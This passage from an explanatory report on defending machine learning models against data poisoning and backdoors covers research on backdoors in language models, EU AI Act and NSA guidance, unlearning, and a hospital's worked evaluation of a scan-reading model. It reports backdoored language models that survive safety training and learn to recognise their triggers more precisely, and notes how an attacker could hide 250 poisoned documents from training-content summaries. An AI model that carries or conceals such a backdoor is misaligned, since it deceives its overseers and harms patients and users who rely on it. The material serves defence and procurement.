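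66 − 15 = 51 = 3 × 17

The answer is right even though the customer doesn't know that 17 is a problem. Repeating this with other random numbers and taking the most common answer protects against an unlucky choice. The method needs only queries, so it works even when inspecting the weights could not reveal the backdoor.

The method relies on a pattern in the correct answers, regardless of the model's internal structure. The proofs apply when the correct answers are close to a linear or polynomial function, or to some other functions with a simple structure. Nobody knows a comparable pattern for the correct reply to an email or the correct diagnosis from a scan.

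According to the TrojAI report, work by Goldwasser and colleagues showed that repair could be practical without perfect detection, and the programme added rounds on repair in its final year. The teams reduced the effect of many backdoors by fine-tuning models or removing parts of them, but couldn't be certain that a repaired model was clean. Ordinary safety training is not a dependable substitute. In a 2024 experiment by Hubinger and colleagues, backdoors survived several kinds of safety training, and training on deliberately difficult prompts sometimes taught models to recognise their triggers more precisely. A model can therefore pass the tests used in its repair and still contain the backdoor.

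### What inspection adds to checks on the data

Disclosing the code and data lets outsiders repeat the developer's checks with their own methods. Their filters may catch records the developer's filters missed, and they can test the model for groups of users the developer overlooked. Disclosure also makes it possible to trace a fault after an incident, as the three successful teams did in Anthropic's exercise.

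Access to the weights makes it possible to check for attacks that never touched the training data. The TrojAI report describes attackers who edit the weights directly or alter the model's architecture, the arrangement of calculations that use the weights. Even a perfect record of the training data wouldn't reveal these changes. A customer who downloads a model usually can't obtain its pretraining data, so scanning the weights is one of the few checks available.

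Interpretability tools can connect a suspicious record with a behaviour, as they did for the chocolate omelette. This helps when a dataset contains thousands of odd but harmless records and the developer needs to know which ones affected the model. The tools can't yet show that a model has no hidden behaviour, because an inspector has to recognise the relevant feature among many others.

A data filter and a model scanner, like two data filters, work best together when they miss different attacks. It is plausible that they do when the trigger is a fixed string that appears in many records. It is less likely when the trigger is defined by meaning, because the poisoned text can look ordinary to the filter, and the model may almost never repeat it, so the scanner can miss it too.

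## Deciding whether a system meets the requirement

A hospital that wants to buy a scan-reading model may receive hashes, filter reports, test scores and a certificate from the supplier. It then has to decide which claims matter, what evidence to accept for each, and what to do if a check fails. Laws and official guidance help it decide what to ask, but they rarely set a pass mark.

### The joint guidance of May 2025

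Guidance from the NSA (2025) and its American, Australian, British and New Zealand partners covers three risks: faulty or poisoned data from outside suppliers, malicious changes to data, and drift after deployment. The agencies recommend ten practices: using reliable sources and recording where data came from, checking hashes, signing revisions, processing data on trusted infrastructure, classifying data and controlling access to it, encrypting it, storing it on certified devices, using privacy-preserving techniques where practical, deleting old data securely, and reassessing the risks regularly.

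The guidance is not legally binding, and nobody certifies systems against it. The agencies advise buyers to consider requiring a formal certificate from dataset and model suppliers that their systems are free from known compromised data. This is weak evidence because it covers only known compromises, so a supplier who had never checked for poisoned data could honestly sign. The agencies would also like suppliers to provide test results for their data filters, which would be more informative. They call the filtering of web-scale data "a best-effort endeavor" and consider it impractical to prescribe exact methods.

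The agencies' recommendation to outnumber a small amount of poisoned data with clean data, so that the model "forgets" the poison, now looks doubtful. Later in 2025, Souly and colleagues found that 250 documents planted a backdoor however much clean text surrounded them. A hospital shouldn't accept the size of a dataset as evidence that it is safe from backdoors.

### Articles 10 and 15 of the EU AI Act

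The EU AI Act is binding, and its strictest rules apply to systems it classes as high-risk. *Article 10*, in the European Commission's official consolidated text, requires datasets for training, validation and testing to be "relevant, sufficiently representative, and to the best extent possible, free of errors and complete" for the intended purpose. They must also suit the place and setting in which people will use the system. Developers' data management must cover the data's origin, labelling, possible biases and gaps. The article gives no error rate or sample size, so two competent assessors could disagree about whether the same dataset is "sufficiently representative".

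Article 15, which covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to change their behaviour by exploiting vulnerabilities. The law firm Lewis Silkin notes that developers must address data and model poisoning "where appropriate". It is unclear whether "unauthorised third parties" includes labelling contractors who have permission to edit the data, though they are among the more likely attackers.

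Neither article applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which came into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk rules because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed areas such as employment, education and law enforcement. For AI in products that other EU laws already regulate, including medical devices, they will apply from 2 August 2028.

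The hospital may have to wait longer than that, because a supplier that sells the first unit of a model before August 2028 can keep selling that model under the old rules until it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if the design hasn't changed, which may help a public hospital. The Commission has until August 2027 to decide where existing product laws protect people well enough to replace parts of the AI Act, so it is not yet clear exactly which duties in Articles 10 and 15 will apply to medical devices.

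Once the rules apply, the supplier will have to write technical documentation showing that the system complies. For most medical AI, a notified body (an independent organisation authorised to assess products) will examine that documentation. Under Annex VII of the Act, the notified body can obtain the training data where necessary and run its own tests if the supplier's are unsatisfactory. It can examine the model's weights only after other methods have failed. The hospital will see only the outcome of the assessment unless its contract gives it further rights.

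### The public summary of training content

The EU has required developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content since August 2025. According to the law firm Cooley, the EU's AI Office gained its enforcement powers in August 2026. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) requires the summary to cover every stage from pretraining to post-training. The summary must name large public datasets and the top 10% of web domains by the amount of content taken from them. Small companies must name the top 5% or the top 1,000 domains.

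The disclosure is mainly meant to help people such as copyright holders exercise their legal rights. The developer doesn't have to list individual documents or the exact mix of sources, and has to name private third-party datasets only if they are already publicly known. An attacker could spread 250 documents across small sites that don't appear on the list, or post them as comments on a large news site whose name wouldn't raise suspicion.

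The AI Office checks whether the developer has completed the template correctly, not whether particular content was in the training data, so a correct template isn't evidence that the data is clean. Developers have a strong reason to complete it, because fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The summary still has some security value. A developer that trained on text from another model already on the market must name that model, which helps a buyer judge the risk of subliminal learning. A company that modifies someone else's model enough to become its legal provider must name the original but has to describe only the data it added, so the hospital would need both companies' summaries for even a rough picture of the training data.

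### Voluntary standards and bills of materials

NIST's taxonomy of attacks, by Vassilev and colleagues, sets no requirements, so a system cannot be certified against it. A hospital can still ask a supplier which of the listed attacks it has tested its system against. NIST's Cyber AI Profile, released as a preliminary draft in December 2025, adapts the institute's general cybersecurity framework to AI. The profile is voluntary, and an organisation uses it to compare its current practices with its goals.

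ISO/IEC 5259 is a series of international standards on data quality for machine learning. One part defines ways to measure quality, and another sets requirements for managing it that an auditor can check. A well-managed process can still produce an unrepresentative dataset if the company chose the wrong population. In January 2026, ETSI, a European standards organisation, published EN 304 223, a baseline security standard for AI that covers a system from design to disposal.

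An AI bill of materials lists the parts of a system, such as datasets, base models and software, with their versions and suppliers. Two common formats for software bills of materials, SPDX and CycloneDX, now have fields for models and datasets. If researchers find poisoned data in a public dataset, a hospital that keeps these lists can quickly see which of its models are affected. This works only if the entries are complete and accurate, and few models on Hugging Face have their training datasets listed in the standard fields. An entry should include a hash, because a name such as "chest scans, version 2" doesn't identify an exact file.

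| Text | Binding? | Certification | Evidence accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint guidance | No | None, though buyers can ask suppliers for a certificate | Records, hashes, signatures, supplier statements |
| AI Act, Articles 10 and 15 | Yes, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Yes, by a notified body for most medical AI | Technical documentation, plus data and tests if the assessor wants them |
| AI Act, public summary | Yes, since August 2025 | None | A completed template |
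| NIST taxonomy | No | None | Not applicable |
| NIST Cyber AI Profile | No | None | Self-assessment |
| ISO/IEC 5259 | Only if a contract or law requires it | An auditor can assess the management process | Process records and quality measurements |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | Only if a contract or law requires it | An assessor can check each provision | Security documents and test results |
| AI bill of materials | Only if a contract or law requires it | None | The list, preferably signed and with hashes |

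Many of these texts call for documentation rather than a particular result. *Article 15*, a compliance guide from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, includes yes-or-no questions such as whether the developer has documented the system's accuracy, error rates and limits. A model that missed 30% of cancers would get a "yes" if the developer had written that figure down. The document is still useful, because a hospital can compare the figure with its own requirement and test whether the figure is true.

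### The hospital's table

Suppose a hospital wants a model that looks for lung cancer in chest scans. The hospital has a newer scanner at its main site and an older one at a smaller site. Before seeing any results, it decides that the model may miss at most 8% of cancers on either scanner. It then lists the supplier's claims.

| Claim | Evidence supplied | What the evidence does not show | Further check required |
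|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody has changed the training scans since staff approved them | Signed Merkle root and a log whose latest hash an outside party holds | Whether the diagnoses were right when staff signed them | Two radiologists read a random sample without seeing the labels |
| The training data contains no poisoned scans | Filter report with catch rates for known attacks | Whether other attacks got through | Accept only the narrower claim that the filters found no sign of those attacks |
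| The supplier trained only on the declared scans | Signed training log | Undeclared batches and the data behind the base model | An auditor replays random segments, and the supplier adds the base model to its bill of materials |
| The model misses 5% of cancers | Score on a public test set | Whether the supplier trained on that set | The supplier commits to the finished model, then the hospital tests it on fresh scans |
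| The model misses at most 8% of cancers on either scanner | Results from 2,000 scans made on newer machines elsewhere | Anything about the older scanner | The hospital tests each scanner separately. The claim fails: the model misses 15% on the older one |
| The model has no backdoor | Clean report from a backdoor detector | Triggers the detector can't find | Compare answers before and after covering marks at the edges of scans, and keep a radiologist's independent reading |
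| The product complies with EU law | Medical-device certificate | Compliance with Articles 10 and 15, which don't yet apply | Write equivalent duties into the contract |

No supplier can prove that its training data contains no poison or that its model has no backdoor, so if the hospital insisted on proof, it would have to reject every supplier or accept a promise instead. The hospital can more realistically require a set of tests and arrange the work so that a hidden fault alone can't determine a patient's treatment. The radiologist should read the scan before seeing the model's answer, because someone who sees "no cancer" first may look less carefully.

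The fourth and fifth claims need an actual test. The hospital selects scans of patients with confirmed cancer, using one scan per patient. On the newer scanner the model misses 20 of 400, and on the older one it misses 30 of 200:

newer scanner: 5% ± 1.96 × √(0.05 × 0.95 ÷ 400) ≈ 5% ± 2.1 points

older scanner: 15% ± 1.96 × √(0.15 × 0.85 ÷ 200) ≈ 15% ± 4.9 points

The upper end for the newer scanner is 7.1%, so the model passes there. For the older scanner, even the lower end, about 10%, is above the limit. The supplier's own result may have been honest, but it came from different machines. The hospital should also count false alarms, since a model that flagged every scan would miss no cancers.

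With a sample of only 200 scans, the newer scanner would have narrowly failed, because the upper end of the interval for a measured rate of 5% would have been about 8.02%. If 2% of scans show cancer, the hospital needs about 20,000 scans to find 400 cases. Collecting that many at 30 scans a day would take 667 days, so the hospital will probably have to use archived scans that the supplier has never seen.

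The hospital may also want to compare patients by ethnicity. Under Article 4a of the amended AI Act, which already applies, organisations that use AI may process such sensitive data when this is strictly necessary to detect or correct harmful bias. They must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, wouldn't work. They must also strictly control access to the sensitive data, not pass it to anyone else, and delete it once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends. The hospital would therefore have to run this comparison itself instead of sending ethnicity records to the supplier.

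Some suppliers will refuse a further check, perhaps because a base model's developer won't disclose its data. The amended Act will require suppliers of high-risk systems and the companies that provide their models, tools, services or components to agree in writing on information and technical access. Most free open-source components are exempt, but general-purpose models are not. Until that rule applies, the hospital should treat an unchecked claim as unproven and decide whether it could tolerate the claim being false.

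### When a check fails

When a training database fails its certificate check, the NSA and its partners advise developers to abort the run and audit the whole database. The cause may be harmless, such as resized images, but continuing would train the model on any altered records before anyone found them. Stopping at this stage mostly means extra staff work and a delay.

If the audit points to one supplier, the developer can quarantine that source by moving its records out of the training store, blocking new deliveries and keeping a sealed copy for investigators. This takes little effort, but it doesn't repair a model already trained on the records. It also removes the source's good data. If the suspect supplier provided most of the scans from older machines, quarantining it would make the model even weaker on those machines.

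Returning to an earlier checkpoint removes everything the model learned after that point. Suppose a run has 100,000 steps, the developer saves a checkpoint every 5,000, and the bad source first appears at step 62,000. The developer can return to step 60,000 and repeat 40% of the run. This works well for data that entered training late, such as one week's spam reports or a batch of fine-tuning examples.

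It rarely works when the developer shuffled all the data together at the start. If the bad source supplied 1% of the records and each batch holds 32, the chance that the first ten batches contain none of them is

0.99³²⁰ ≈ 4%

Almost every saved checkpoint would then have been trained on some of the bad data. The developer also needs a trustworthy log to know when the source first appeared.

Retraining from the beginning without the bad records removes their direct influence, provided the developer has found them all and the starting model is clean. It takes as much computation as the original run, and everyone has to repeat the tests because the model is new. If retraining counts as a significant design change after August 2028, a product sold under the old rules would also have to meet the new ones.

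Targeted removal, or unlearning, is meant to achieve the same result as full retraining with less computation, but the evidence so far suggests that it works poorly against poisoning. In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (2024), Pawelczyk and colleagues tested several practical methods on image classifiers and language models and found that they failed to remove the effects of several kinds of poisoning, even with a fairly large computing budget. A developer also usually finds only some of the bad records, a problem Goel and colleagues examined in *Corrective Machine Unlearning* (2024). Most methods failed under that condition, and so did full retraining without the records that had been found. One method had limited success when only a small part of the bad data had been identified.

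Removal is more dependable if the developer planned for it. Bourtoule and colleagues proposed dividing the data into groups, training a separate model on each, and retraining only the models that had used the deleted records. With 50 models and all of one supplier's records in the same group, removing that supplier would mean retraining one model, or about 2% of the computation. If the records were spread over all 50 groups, the developer would have to retrain every model, saving no computation. As with partition aggregation, this method lowers accuracy.

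Fine-tuning a backdoored model on clean data is another repair that takes little compute, but it can leave the backdoor in place. A customer should treat a model repaired by unlearning or fine-tuning as unproven, even if the known trigger no longer works.

Restricting use is the quickest response, and it suits the hospital's failed claim. The hospital can buy the model for the newer scanner and keep it off the older one. If radiologists need ten minutes for each of the older scanner's 30 daily scans, reading them without help takes five hours a day. They already spend that time, so the hospital loses an expected saving but doesn't put patients at greater risk. If the hospital suspected a backdoor, it would have to suspend the model on both scanners until someone had resolved the suspicion, because a trigger could appear on a scan from either machine.

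The supplier could then add scans from older machines and retrain. Before using the new version, the hospital should test it on scans from both scanners again, because a change that improves results on one can worsen them on the other. If the hospital gave the supplier the 30 missed scans for the repair, it can't use them in the new test.
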